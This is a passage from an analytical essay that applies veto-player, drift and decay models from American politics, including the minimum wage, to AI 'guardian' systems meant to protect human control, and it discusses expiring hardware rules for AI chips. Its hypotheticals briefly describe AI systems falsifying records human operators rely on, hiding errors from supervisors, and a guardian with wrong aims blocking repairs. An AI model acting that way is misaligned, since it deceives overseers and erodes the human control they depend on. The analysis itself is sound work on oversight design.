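The political scientist Jacob Hacker described this process in American social policy in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He used the word "drift" for changes in a policy's effects that occur without significant changes in its structure. Most scholars then believed that the American welfare state had come through the 1980s and 1990s largely intact because most of its programmes had survived attempts to cut them, a conclusion Paul Pierson had reached in 1994. Hacker replied that such studies covered the programmes' rules but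 not their effects. Jobs had become less secure, families broke up more often and fewer low-paid workers had health cover through their employers, so the same programmes protected people against a smaller share of the risks they faced. Opponents who could not repeal a programme could still weaken it by blocking updates to it.

One of Hacker's cases concerns a 1974 law on workplace benefits. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Employers rushed to set up such plans, which let them escape regulation and share less risk with other firms. When states later tried to extend health cover to more people, the clause hindered them. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the law, which he thought they managed fairly easily.

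Hacker linked this to Tsebelis's theory. The United States has many veto players, and its parties were moving apart, so large new laws were hard to pass. He expected drift where lawmakers can hardly change a policy and the people who run it have little room to adapt it. Joint approval makes changing a policy as hard as it can be for any given set of guardians. The room to adapt depends on how much guardians and officials may do under existing rules without a vote. If they can reinterpret an old safeguard to cover a new kind of AI system, human control may hold up even if the guardians never agree on anything new.

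Drift also reverses which side has to act. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) explains that the policy's old opponents can now get what they want by doing nothing, while its supporters have to win at every stage.

### The federal minimum wage

Hacker and Pierson gave the American minimum wage as an obvious example of their argument that gridlock is not neutral. Congress sets the federal rate in dollars and has not linked it to prices, so it loses value whenever prices rise. The rate has stood at $7.25 an hour since July 2009. Congress has not voted to cut it, but inflation has reduced its buying power to $4.64, a loss of 36 per cent, according to *The Democrats' first 'affordability' remedy should be raising the federal minimum wage*, a Los Angeles Times commentary from November 2026. A rate that had kept up with prices would be $11.33.

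CEPR, a think tank that favours a higher minimum wage, says in *The Federal Minimum Wage Hits a Seven-Decade Low* that these 17 years are the longest period without a rise since the minimum wage began in 1938. It also reports that 86 per cent of likely voters, including 84 per cent of Republicans, think $7.25 is too little for an average worker to afford basic necessities. This suggests that a minority is blocking a popular change, although the question did not ask how high the rate should be.

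The federal minimum wage has lost value before. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Minimum Wage* records a fall of 30 per cent in the 1980s and 20 per cent between the mid-1990s and 2007. Each time, Congress eventually raised the rate. Veto-player theory would predict this pattern if the rate's value fell until even the most reluctant veto player wanted it higher. A longer fall would then mean the most reluctant player now prefers a lower rate than before. But a change in who controls Congress could produce the same pattern.

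Some veto players might never agree. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would prefer no minimum wage. A legislator with the same view would reject every rise, however little the existing rate was worth. Some states avoid the problem by linking their own minimum wages to prices, so the rate rises unless someone stops it.

### How much American policy change drift explains

The Cato Institute argues that the frozen federal minimum wage is misleading because 30 states and many cities have set higher ones. Its national average, weighted by working-age population, rose from $7.45 in January 2010 to $12.13 in January 2026, an increase of about 8 per cent after inflation. Without California, New York, Washington state and the District of Columbia, the average was $10.85, worth roughly as much as $7.25 in 2010. The federal rate still applied to 37.5 per cent of working-age Americans.

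The conservative site Townhall's *The Federal Minimum Wage Has Been Basically Repealed* (2026) quotes the economist Jason Furman's remark that 17 years had "effectively repealed" the federal minimum. The share of hourly workers earning that rate or less fell from 4.9 per cent in 2009 to 1.0 per cent in 2025. Townhall takes this as evidence that markets raise wages without help from Congress. The decline is also a clear case of drift, since a law that once set pay for millions now affects very few, though its wording hasn't changed. The dispute is over how much harm followed, which depends on what employers, states and cities did in the meantime.

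Galvin and Hacker expect people who lose from drift to look for such ways around it in state governments, courts or public agencies. These substitutes are usually incomplete, and for the minimum wage they left out 20 states. The equivalent for guardians would be a parliament or court that could restore human control without the guardians' consent. Drift would be more dangerous if only the guardians could act.

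Hacker and Pierson claim that the failure to update policy has been central to the growth of inequality in the United States. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012) quotes their 2010 definition, which counts a change as drift only if policymakers know of alternatives and fail to adopt them because of pressure from intense minorities or actors who exploit veto points. Simple inaction doesn't count, so drift is hard to measure, because one has to know why nothing passed.

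The tax treatment of investment managers shows why it can be hard to attribute drift to veto points. Farrell (2010), in *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift*, recounts Hacker and Pierson's example of an old loophole that let hedge fund managers pay the lower capital gains rate on their fees. Efforts to close it failed in the Senate. A commenter on Farrell's post said that a fair number of Democrats had also opposed closing it. If so, the efforts may have lacked even a simple majority, and the Senate's supermajority rule would do little to explain their failure.

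Farrell also noticed a tension with Hacker and Pierson's earlier book *Off Center*, in which they expected Republican tax cuts with expiry dates to bring lasting change because the people who benefited would press for renewal. Those cuts were new legislation, not drift. Hacker had acknowledged in 2004 that some drift is inadvertent, and that policies also change when officials or employers use their discretion or when lawmakers add new programmes beside old ones.

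Drift can expand a policy as well as shrink it, and it sometimes ends in reform. Of the four cases that Galvin and Hacker studied, drift expanded welfare and disability insurance and contracted health care and labour law. Major legislation eventually followed in welfare and health care. They chose the cases for variety, so the sample cannot show how often drift ends in reform. The American evidence is good evidence that blocking can change a policy's results, but it does not establish what share of American policy change happened this way.

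### The guardians at 2, 5 and 9 as control falls

Callander and Krehbiel built a formal model of lawmaking in which a policy's effects can change by themselves. They separate the policy *p* from its outcome *x*:

*x* = *p* + *ω*

Here *ω* stands for the state of the world. The outcome changes with *ω* even when the policy stays the same. A new law needs the consent of the median legislator and two pivotal legislators, one on each side of the median. The paper is mainly about how legislators might delegate the adjustments to an agency. In its model, *ω* is as likely to rise as to fall, whereas the argument about guardians assumes that it only falls.

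Let the scale from 0 to 10 now measure the human control that people actually have, which may be less than the rules were meant to protect. The rules initially secure a level of 8, and nobody changes them. Human control then falls by half a point a year, a rate chosen purely for illustration. After *t* years the level is

*x* = 8 − 0.5*t*

until it reaches 0. The three guardians still want levels of 2, 5 and 9.

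| Year | Level of control | Guardian at 2 wants | Guardian at 5 wants | Guardian at 9 wants | What all three can agree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Less control | Less control | More control | Nothing |
| 6 | 5 | Less control | No change | More control | Nothing |
| 8 | 4 | Less control | More control | More control | Nothing |
| 12 | 2 | No change | More control | More control | Nothing |
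| 14 | 1 | More control | More control | More control | Levels between 1 and 3 |

The guardian at 9 can veto any proposal by the other two to lower human control, but its veto cannot stop the erosion. After year 6, the guardian at 5 also wants control restored. Under a two-of-three rule, the two could then restore it together, but under joint approval the guardian at 2 can block them until control drops below 2, after year 12. By year 14 control is at 1, and the guardians can agree to raise it to 3 at most. Even that would require stricter rules than before, ones that would have secured a level of 10 at the start.

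Without the guardian at 2, the other two could act as soon as control fell below 5, after 6 years. If a guardian at 1 joined the original three, they could not act until control fell below 1, after 14 years. Adding a guardian at 7 instead would change nothing. In general, if control starts at *s*, falls by *r* a year and the lowest ideal level among the guardians is *L*, they must wait

(*s* − *L*) / *r*

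years before they can agree to raise it. The most tolerant guardian sets the floor, however many others want to act sooner.

Raising control once might not end the problem. Suppose the guardians raise control to just under 3 in year 14 but the erosion continues. Within two years control is back at 2, and the guardians cannot raise it again until it falls further. Control would then keep rising and falling around the level that the guardian at 2 prefers. An intervention that stopped the erosion would end this cycle, but the guardian at 2 would still want the erosion to stop when control is close to 2.

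### If guardians look ahead, weigh other concerns or trade

The example assumes that guardians judge only present results. A guardian that looked ahead might agree sooner. Suppose someone proposes in year 10, when control is at 3, to hold it there permanently. A guardian whose ideal is 2 refuses if it considers only the present, because it gains nothing. But suppose it adds up how far control will be from that ideal in each of the eight years from year 10 to year 17. The total is 8 if control stays at 3 and 8.5 if control keeps falling until it reaches 0, so the guardian accepts.

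But if the guardian at 2 expects everyone will still be able to stop the decline in year 12, it would rather wait and hold control at exactly 2. In this example, foresight leads to earlier agreement only if the most tolerant guardian doubts that the decline can still be stopped later.

The guardians here also care only about human control. In the earlier example with surveillance, the guardians at 2 and 9 were content with the existing amount, while the one at 5 wanted three points more. Suppose that by year 8 control has fallen to 4, and the AI systems that took over from people have also increased surveillance by six points. A plan that raises control to 5 and halves the increase in surveillance would reduce the distance to each guardian's ideal, from about 6.3 to 4.2 for the guardian at 2, from about 3.2 to 0 for the guardian at 5, and from about 7.8 to 5 for the guardian at 9. All three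 would accept it, four years before they could agree to raise control alone. But a second concern can also cause new refusals, as it did when the guardian at 5 rejected less surveillance. Adding one can therefore speed up or delay agreement, which makes the timing harder to predict.

Trading across issues would help more. Between 2 and 5, each point of restored control brings two guardians a point closer to their ideals and takes the third a point further away. If a point matters equally to all three, the two that gain could win the third's consent by offering it enough support on another issue. Trade could then hold control at 5 but no higher, because above 5 each further point helps only one guardian and hurts two. The guardian whose ideal is 2 could still demand a lot, since until year 12 every year of delay brings control closer to that level.

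### Why gradual disempowerment may fit the pattern

The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could produce this kind of drift, because each step benefits someone. A firm that lets AI systems choose its suppliers and investments may decide faster than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that insist on strict human oversight could then become uncompetitive. Firms and workers also invest less in skills they expect AI to take over, so human work gets worse compared with AI work even before the AI is ready. This makes the next transfer of decisions look more sensible. A guardian at 2 could judge each step worthwhile.

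Small steps also give the guardians less reason to act at any one moment. In year 13 of the example, control is at 1.5, only half a point below what the guardian at 2 wants. If that guardian thinks an intervention is worth the risk only when it brings control at least a full point closer to its ideal, it will refuse until year 14. Galvin and Hacker warn that people may recognise drift only when it is well advanced, and that by then those who want to block a correction, such as companies that had grown rich by replacing human decisions in this case, may have become very powerful.

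The guardians' standards might also fall. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. People who grow up with AI systems running most offices may regard a low level of human control as normal. Guardians that learn human preferences from recent writing and behaviour could pick up the lower standard, especially if AI systems produced much of that writing. Suppose the most tolerant guardian's ideal starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 a year. Control then falls to that ideal in year 15, at a level of 0.5, instead of in year 12, at a level of 2. If the ideal fell as fast as control, the guardians would never agree to act.

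This part of the argument is speculative. We can measure how fast inflation erodes a fixed wage, but nobody has a comparable measure for human control. Human control might fall in some fields and recover in others, or stop falling once people noticed what they had lost. If the losses did not keep accumulating, vetoes would do less harm than in the wage example.

### Guardians with nothing to gain

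The people who block repairs in the American examples often profit from doing so. Employers escaped regulation, and fund managers paid less tax. A guardian built to protect human control has no staff to replace and earns nothing when people lose influence. It may therefore have no reason to let that control erode. If so, the comparison with American politics exaggerates the danger.

But the guardian at 2 has no such motive. It blocks its colleagues because it thinks more control would do more harm than good. Some people may oppose a higher minimum wage for a similar reason. The Los Angeles Times cites a 2015 poll that asked 42 leading economists whether a $15 minimum would reduce the employment of low-paid workers. 38 per cent were uncertain, 26 per cent thought it would and 24 per cent thought it would not. A legislator who votes against a rise because she fears for those workers' jobs has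 the same effect on the law as one who does so on behalf of employers.

A guardian's builder may also have its own interests. A company that sells AI to replace office workers could train its guardian, even unintentionally, to treat a low level of human control as enough.

The objection is stronger on how far apart the guardians' ideal levels of control would be. Systems that share a purpose might want levels of 7, 8 and 9. Control starting at 8 would then fall below the lowest ideal after 2 years, and by year 4 the guardians could agree to raise it from 6 to almost 8, so joint approval would allow little erosion. The danger depends mainly on how low the most tolerant guardian's ideal is, and much less on how many guardians have a veto. The problem changes from drift to decay once control falls below every guardian's ideal, because further loss then hurts all of them.

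## The case that a shared harm brings guardians to agree

A loss that hurts every guardian gives each a reason to repair it, even if they disagree about how much control people should have. For example, guardians might disagree about how many loans a bank officer should approve in person, but all object if an AI system began to falsify the files she reads. Two models of lawmaking suggest that such losses, and even uncertainty about future losses, can end a deadlock that the basic theory treats as permanent. Both models describe legislatures, so applying them to guardians is an inference.

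### Why decay makes every policy replaceable

*Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) starts from a puzzle about the United States Congress. If no policy between the veto players' ideal points can change, Congress should eventually run out of laws to pass. Yet it has enacted more than 20,000 statutes since 1789 and still passes several hundred in each new Congress. Many are symbolic, but many others substantially change existing law. Elections can shift the range of frozen policies by replacing some veto players, but Callander and Martin point out that these shifts do not correlate with how much Congress legislates.

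Callander and Martin's explanation is that changes in the world make a policy work less well. They call this decay, and unlike drift, it hurts everyone. When inflation erodes a minimum wage, which is an example of drift, employers gain what workers lose, so the two sides' representatives cannot agree on a correction. Decay occurred when cars arrived in American cities in the early twentieth century and the existing traffic rules could not prevent widespread deaths, including those of thousands of children. Everyone could agree that the rules had to change, although the new ones favoured drivers over pedestrians. Callander and Martin also cite securities rules written for stocks and bonds, which were inadequate for monitoring new mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

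Their model has a proposer, who drafts policies, and a voter, who can only accept or refuse them. A policy has a position *x*, on which the two disagree, and a quality *q*, which both want to be as high as possible. The highest quality is 0, so a policy that works badly has a negative *q*. The voter's ideal position is 0 and the proposer's is *π*, which is greater than 0. In the main version of the model, the voter values a policy at

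*q* − *a* · *x*²

and the proposer values it at

*q* − *b* · (*x* − *π*)²

where *a* and *b* measure how much each cares about position compared with quality.

In each round, both actors see how much quality the policy is about to lose. The proposer then offers a replacement. If the voter accepts, the replacement takes effect at once, and nobody suffers from the decay. If the voter refuses, the old policy stays in force with its lower quality. The policy in force at the end of the round becomes the status quo for the next one.

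Without decay, no position between 0 and *π* could change. But if quality is about to fall even slightly, both players would prefer the same position at full quality. Every policy is therefore open to replacement, even one exactly at the voter's ideal point.

But the proposer doesn't have to offer the same position. Suppose *a* is 1, the policy stands at 0 and its quality is about to fall by 0.25. If the voter refuses, she is left with a policy worth −0.25 to her. A repaired policy at position *x* is worth −*x*² to her, so she will accept any position up to 0.5. A proposer whose ideal is 1 will offer 0.5, and the voter gives up half a point in exchange for the repair.

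When quality is about to fall by 0.25 again, the voter will accept a move to about 0.71, then 0.87 and finally 1. In general, if quality is about to fall by *d*, a policy at *x* moves to

√(*x*² + *d*/*a*)

or to *π* if that is nearer. The steps get smaller because each further move costs the voter more. After four rounds, the proposer has its ideal policy, which the voter values at −1. She would have been equally well off if she had refused every repair and let quality fall to −1, so the entire benefit of the repairs has gone to the proposer.

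Callander and Martin prove that, with these preferences, a voter who looks ahead gains nothing by refusing the first offer. If she refused, quality would keep falling until she would accept even the proposer's ideal policy, and the proposer knows this. Both would prefer to fix the policy permanently at some point in between, but the voter could not trust the proposer to leave it there once the next loss of quality gave the proposer new leverage.

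The model predicts constant lawmaking, and Callander and Martin warn against taking it as a description of real politics. Its main use is to show that disagreement alone cannot explain deadlock over a problem that everyone wants solved.

### Repairing safeguards for human control

For guardians, position could be the level of human control that the rules protect, and quality could be how reliably the safeguards work. With guardians at 2, 5 and 9 and a status quo of 4, the basic theory allows no change. Suppose an AI system then starts to alter the records that human operators rely on. The operators still have the same formal powers, but the quality of their safeguards falls by 5. If each guardian values a policy at its quality minus the squared distance from its ideal level, a guardian with ideal level *g* accepts repaired safeguards at level *x* when

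(*x* − *g*)² ≤ (4 − *g*)² + 5

The guardian at 2 accepts any level up to 5, and the guardian at 9 accepts any level above about 3.5. The guardian at 5 accepts everything between these limits. All three can therefore agree on a repair that leaves control anywhere from about 3.5 to 5. Restoring the old level of 4 satisfies every guardian that dislikes the damage, so adding more such guardians could not bring back the deadlock.

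The outcome depends heavily on which guardian drafts the plan. The guardians at 5 and 9 would each propose 5, which would give people more control than they had before the attack. The guardian at 2 would propose about 3.5, and the guardian at 9 would accept this loss of control in return for reliable records. A shared harm can therefore get the guardians to act and still leave people with less control than they had before the attack.

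This argument assumes that every guardian dislikes the harm. A guardian with the wrong aims might welcome falsified records and block the repair alone.

Even sound guardians may disagree about whether a loss is a harm. If an AI system replaces the people who approve loans and makes fewer mistakes than they did, the guardian at 2 may be pleased, so the loss of human control is drift for this group of guardians. If the system also hides its mistakes from the bank's supervisors, all three guardians may object, and that part of the problem is decay. Gradual disempowerment could involve both, but the steps that benefit someone are more likely to be drift.

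Decay pushes veto players towards agreement, but Callander and Martin argue that the prospect of drift makes gridlock worse. A legislator who compromises today risks later changes pushing the result further in the wrong direction. The optimistic case for joint approval is therefore much stronger for sabotage, forged evidence and failing equipment than for a slow transfer of decision-making that some guardians approve of.

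### What brings delay back

Callander and Martin found that their basic model produces too much lawmaking, so they looked for conditions that would slow it down. One is that each proposal takes effort. The proposer then waits until quality has fallen far enough to make the attempt worthwhile, which also lets it demand a larger concession.

A more serious delay occurs when the voter sees the decay before the proposer does. Callander and Martin had in mind a president whose officials notice problems before Congress does. The proposer eventually learns about each loss, but by then another may have occurred, so it always has to guess the latest loss.

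For example, suppose quality falls by 0.1 each round, but the proposer always assumes the latest loss is 0.15. In the first round, it offers a position of about 0.39, which would lower the voter's payoff by 0.15. She knows the damage is only 0.1, so she refuses. In the second round, the proposer knows about the first loss of 0.1 and assumes another 0.15, so it offers 0.5. The true total is 0.2, so she refuses again. If quality had fallen by 0.4 all at once in the first round, she would have accepted the first offer.

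In Callander and Martin's model, the proposer chooses the best offer for the range of losses it expects, instead of making a fixed guess, and refusals become less likely as damage builds up. They still find that sudden crises get immediate responses, while slow losses are more likely to accumulate. The voter also does at least as well as she would if both sides had the same information, because an uncertain proposer makes more cautious demands. She therefore has little reason to end the delay by sharing what she knows.

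When the proposer sees the decay first, there is no such delay. In the paper's equilibrium, the proposer makes the same offer whether the latest loss is large or small, and the voter accepts. If the voter were willing to give up more whenever the proposer reported a large loss, the proposer would exaggerate the loss.

Slow losses of human control that only some guardians notice could cause the same delay. Suppose the guardian at 2 monitors banks and finds that loan officers have stopped reading their files. The guardian at 9 drafts the repair plan, overestimates the damage and asks for more control than the guardian at 2 will accept. Having the guardian that discovers a problem draft the plan might avoid this refusal, but it would also give that guardian more influence over the result.

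Sharing evidence would address the problem more directly. Under joint approval, a guardian that wants to intervene must provide evidence, but one that prefers to wait does not have to. If guardians had to report every loss, with evidence that others could check, they would be closer to the version of the model in which they repair decay at once. The model may also overstate the delay, because it treats each loss as independent of earlier ones. A real decline often continues at a similar pace, so a guardian that had misjudged it could correct its next proposal.

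Fear of later concessions can cause delay even when everyone has the same information. Callander and Martin consider a policy that works so well that the voter would prefer it to her own ideal position. She still refuses it when the proposer first offers it, because each later repair would start from the new position and move further towards the proposer's ideal. A guardian at 2 might refuse an unusually reliable safeguard at level 6 for the same reason.

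That guardian might be more willing to accept a measure the group could easily undo. *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) uses a model with several veto players to explain why governments often regulate pollution with quotas and technology standards when a tax would be cheaper. In the model, inefficient measures are politically easier to repeal. Guardians might therefore agree to shut down a whole AI system when they could not agree to restrict its permissions. The shutdown would do more damage, but all of them would want to end it once the danger had passed.

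### When refusing a repair brings power

Decay can also help the side that blocks a repair. In an interview for *Why Politicians Have Incentives to Let Outdated Policies Linger* (Waikar, 2017), Callander suggested that this had happened with the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. Politicians of both parties agreed that the law needed changes, but in his view Republicans used its problems to try to move health policy fundamentally to the right. They had not succeeded by then, partly because the party's factions disagreed. Republicans who objected to the law on principle might have acted the same way, so the case illustrates the theory but does not test it.

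Callander and Martin's *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (2025) added this incentive to their model. Voters tend to blame the governing party when a problem persists, so the opposition can improve its chances of winning power by blocking a solution. Their example is the 2024 border security bill, which gave Republicans several things they had long wanted, including more detention and tighter limits on asylum claims. Donald Trump argued that passing it would help President Biden in the coming election, and all but one Senate Republican voted against it in May.

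In the main version of this model, the opposition takes over the right to propose whenever it refuses a repair. It sometimes refuses even though another policy would make both sides better off. In Callander and Martin's numerical example, the opposition refuses about half the time when policy is at its own ideal point, since the proposer then has little to offer. Damage can build up over several rounds, but only if each new loss is small.

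These failures were less frequent when the parties were further apart. When Callander and Martin increased the gap between ideal points from 0.75 to 1.25, the average loss compared with a permanent policy at the midpoint fell from about 0.06 to about 0.03. Parties that were further apart had more room to offer each other concessions. In Tsebelis's model, agreement cannot become easier when one player moves directly away from another. The results differ because Callander and Martin add decay and competition for power.

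A guardian system could create similar incentives by accident. Suppose that whenever a guardian's plan was rejected, the human overseers transferred its right to draft interventions to one of the guardians that had refused. The other guardians could then gain influence by rejecting good plans. Rotating the role on a fixed schedule would weaken this incentive, but a guardian due to draft next could still benefit from waiting until the problem got worse.

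### Why opponents may let an agency adjust policy

Decay brings opponents together because they all dislike the result. Drift always pleases somebody, but Callander and Krehbiel looked for a way to reach agreement about it. In their two-period model, a policy *p* produces the outcome *x* = *p* + *ω*. In the first period, *ω* is 0, so a law has exactly the result legislators intended. Before the second, a random shock moves the result up or down by *γ*, with equal probability, and everyone sees which way it moved.

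In each period the median legislator can propose a law to the two pivotal legislators. The law can fix the policy precisely or let an agency choose it. Each legislator's loss in a period is the squared distance between the result and their ideal point. Because squaring gives large distances disproportionate weight, legislators prefer a certain result to an uncertain one with the same average.

In one of Callander and Krehbiel's examples, the pivotal legislators have ideal points at 0 and 2, the existing law produces 1.5, and a shock then moves the result by 0.5 in either direction. If they keep the law fixed, the result in the second period will be either 1 or 2. Over both periods, the left legislator expects a loss of 4.75 and the right legislator 0.75. An agency that wants 1.5 and can adjust policy after the shock would keep the result there in both periods. Their losses would fall to 4.5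 and 0.5, so both gain from giving the agency power, even though they could not agree on a new law that set a fixed policy. They would accept any agency with an ideal point between about 1.39 and 1.54.

The legislators could promise to make the adjustment themselves, but if the shock moved the result from 1.5 to 2, the right legislator would welcome the change and block the correction. The left legislator would do the same after a shock in the other direction. If they have already given the power to an agency, either can veto the other's attempt to take it back. In *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics* (Andrews 2015), Callander gave the example of politicians who disagree about whether the top tax rate should be 33 or 39 per cent but both want its effects to stay steady as the economy changes.

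Callander and Krehbiel caution that the legislator who drafts the law can use everyone's fear of the shock to limit the agency in ways that favour the drafter. Suppose the median legislator's ideal point is 0.9 and the agency still wants 1.5. By their formula, the median would set an upper limit on policy of about 1.63. After a downward shock, the agency would need to raise policy to 2 to keep the result at 1.5, but the limit holds the result to about 1.13, which the median prefers. The right legislator's expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but this is no worse than having no agency, so that legislator still consents.

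The limit wastes some of the possible gain. An unrestricted agency at 1.39 would be just as good for the right legislator and better for the other two, but the median legislator prefers to impose the limit when the agency is at 1.5. Callander and Krehbiel conclude that legislators could use agencies to remove the effects of random shocks completely, but typically would not.

### One agent acting for all the guardians

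Guardians could use the same arrangement by authorising a single AI agent to adjust safeguards as conditions change. Suppose control is now at 5 and the guardians again want 2, 5 and 9. They expect a shock that will move control up or down by 2 with equal probability. Each guardian measures its loss as the squared distance from its preferred level over two periods. An agent that held control at 5 would reduce every guardian's expected loss by 4, as the table shows.

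| Guardian's ideal level | Loss under fixed rules if control may move to 3 or 7 | Loss if an agent holds control at 5 | Loss under fixed rules if control is certain to fall to 3 | Loss if an agent holds control at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 36 | 32 | 52 | 50 |

The agreement depends on uncertainty about which way control will move. If the guardian at 2 thinks control is more than twice as likely to fall as to rise, it will refuse an agent that holds control at 5, because it expects drift to bring control closer to its own ideal. When a fall is certain, the guardian loses 10 under fixed rules and 18 under the agent. Since gradual disempowerment mostly moves control in one direction, Callander and Krehbiel's argument applies to it less well than to unpredictable shocks.

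A compromise may still be possible. If control is certain to fall to 3, all three guardians would prefer an agent that held it at 4 in both periods. People would lose some control immediately but would avoid losing more later. This compromise requires the guardians to recognise the decline early and care enough about the second period, and it permanently sets control at a level that two of the three consider too low.

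Letting a single agent adjust safeguards also brings back the danger that joint approval was meant to remove. Callander and Krehbiel assume that everyone knows what the agency wants and that it obeys the limits in the law. Guardians could not be sure of either. An agent with the wrong aims could weaken safeguards without anyone else's approval. If withdrawing its authority required every guardian's consent, one guardian that liked the results could block the withdrawal.

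Strict limits on what the agent may change would reduce the damage it could do but also prevent it from correcting large shocks. The guardians could instead let any one of them suspend the agent. This would make the agent safer, but it would not guarantee that the adjustments continue, because the guardian at 2 could easily leave the agreement as soon as control began to fall towards its ideal.

Some policies adjust automatically, so they don't need an agent to update them. The United States, for example, increases Social Security pensions when prices rise. Callander and Martin regard this as an exception because inflation is unusually easy to measure, and even so, experts still argue about which price index to use. They also expect the agenda setter to resist efficient agencies, because it gains no leverage from problems that agencies solve promptly. Guardians that wanted safeguards to adjust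 automatically would first have to agree on how to measure human control, and the guardian that usually drafts the repairs might have a reason to prevent agreement.

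## The case for changing what happens when guardians disagree

Social Security pensions and the federal minimum wage depend on the same Congress and the same presidential veto, but they have opposite defaults. Pensions rise with prices unless lawmakers stop the increase, whereas the minimum wage loses value unless lawmakers raise it. On this view, the default when guardians fail to agree matters more than how many of them hold a veto. A better default would protect human control during a deadlock instead of letting it erode.

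### Requiring consent for each loss of control

In the earlier example, human control starts at 8 and falls by half a point a year, and the guardian at 2 can block every repair until after year 12.

Suppose instead that nobody may transfer decisions from people to AI systems until every guardian consents. In the first year, someone requests transfers that would lower human control from 8 to 7.5. The guardians at 2 and 5 agree, because both want people to have less control than they do now. The guardian at 9 refuses, because control is already a point below its ideal and would fall further. The request fails, and the same thing happens every year, so control stays at 8.

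Both rules give the same guardians the same vetoes. When repairs need consent, the most tolerant guardian sets the floor on control, but requiring consent for losses instead lets the strictest guardian set it. The table compares the two rules for several groups, assuming control starts at 8 and each request would lower it by half a point.

| Guardians' ideal levels | How far control falls before all can agree to raise it | Where control settles if every loss needs consent |
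|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 9 | 2 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 5 and 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 and 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 7 | 8 |

Adding a guardian can never speed up a repair under the old rule or make a loss easier to approve under the new one. People who want to protect human control would therefore want few guardians to be able to veto repairs and many to be able to veto losses.

The size of each request also matters. If the only guardians are at 2 and 5, half-point losses stop at 5, because the guardian at 5 refuses to go lower. But that guardian would accept a single change from 8 to 2.5, because 2.5 is slightly closer to its ideal than 8 is. If it later asked to return to 5, the guardian at 2 would refuse. Limiting how much control people can lose in one step would prevent this.

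Requiring consent for losses preserves the control people have when the rule begins. If control were at 4 then, the guardians at 5 and 9 could stop any further loss, but the guardian at 2 could still block a rise. The rule would therefore protect more control the earlier it took effect.

### Losses that nobody submits for approval

The main objection is that gradual disempowerment comes through countless private choices that nobody submits for approval. A loan officer who stops reading her files doesn't ask the guardians first, and neither does a minister who gets used to signing whatever an AI system drafts for him. Many of these choices are sensible, and each is too small to matter much on its own. Human control could still decline even if the guardian at 9 vetoed every request it received, because most of the choices that reduce control would never be submitted to it.

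A law could require people to ask for consent, but it would have to exempt trivial choices. Suppose it exempts any choice that lowers control by less than 0.05. A hundred choices that each lower it by 0.04 would then take control from 8 to 4 without a vote. A cap on the total would prevent this only if someone could measure the total, and nobody can yet do so reliably.

Onni Aarne and James Petrie met a similar difficulty in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, their proposal for AI chips that enforce rules on their own use. A chip can check some technical facts about a computation, but whether the computation is malicious often depends on what people do with the results. So it seems a chip could not detect whether the model it runs is advising a loan officer or has replaced her.

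The new default would work better where an AI system needs formal permission to act, such as access to an account to move money or legal authority to sign contracts for a company. Guardians could control these permissions and make them expire. For example, a bank's permission to use AI for lending might lapse every two years unless all the guardians renewed it. At renewal they would check how many files the officers still read, and could find losses the bank had never reported. The guardian at 9 could then refuse to renew the permission even though no rule had changed.

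Expiring permissions would therefore stop some of the drift that can continue when repairs need joint approval. They would not affect a voter who lets an AI system choose her candidate, or the slow cultural changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government that tried to license such choices would threaten human control in a different way.

### When the strictest guardian blocks harmless changes

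When people have to ask, the strictest guardian may refuse harmless changes. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to schedule its cleaners, which would lower human control from 8 to 7.99. In the basic theory, the guardian whose ideal is 9 refuses because any loss moves control further from that ideal. Even if control stayed at 8, the guardian would gain nothing by consenting. Patients would miss out on cleaner wards for no good reason, and thousands of similar refusals could add up to serious harm.

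A guardian that also cared about benefits would refuse less often. Suppose it values a policy at its quality minus the squared distance from the guardian's ideal, as in the models with quality described earlier. When control falls from 8 to 7.5, the squared distance for the guardian at 9 rises from 1 to 2.25, so it would consent if the change improved quality by more than 1.25. The next half-point reduction would have to improve quality by more than 1.75, and the one after that by more than 2.25, so the guardian would become harder to persuade as control fell.

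This would let useful systems through but also weaken the protection. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to give up influence because AI does the work better or more cheaply. A guardian that trades control for benefits could approve much of what it was supposed to prevent.

Under joint approval over losses, a strict guardian could also use its veto to bargain. The guardian at 9, for example, could allow the hospital's scheduling system only if the others backed its position on an unrelated question. A hospital that expects a refusal also has a reason not to apply. It might describe the AI system as only an adviser and tell its managers to follow the advice. Stricter control over requests could therefore mean that more of the loss comes from decisions the guardians never see.

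### Rules for AI chips that expire

Aarne and Petrie worked out in some detail how a group whose members all hold vetoes could keep its rules up to date. Under their scheme, each AI chip would carry a second processor that enforces the rules. It might refuse to train a model above a certain size, for example, unless the model had passed safety tests. The rules would work as follows:

- Every approver must sign a new set of rules cryptographically before any chip will accept it. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would store the keys for checking their signatures in the processor during assembly.
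- Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, which a clock on the chip measures.
- If the owner has not installed newer rules by then, the chip locks down or returns to a more restrictive baseline.
- If the approvers cannot all agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

The earliest rules might last only a month so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly. Later ones could last longer, unless AI began to change so fast that the approvers needed to revise them often. Forced expiry also removes an opportunity to cheat. Without it, a state could put off installing stricter rules after its rivals had installed them, and become the only one still able to do what those rules forbid.

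Aarne and Petrie favour unanimity for new rules because it makes it hard for one group to use the system for its own political ends. But they warn that the most risk-tolerant approver largely determines how much risk the whole system accepts, because every approver must agree that a danger justifies a new rule. A larger group will generally include a more tolerant member. It will also take longer to agree, which could be a serious problem when AI develops quickly.

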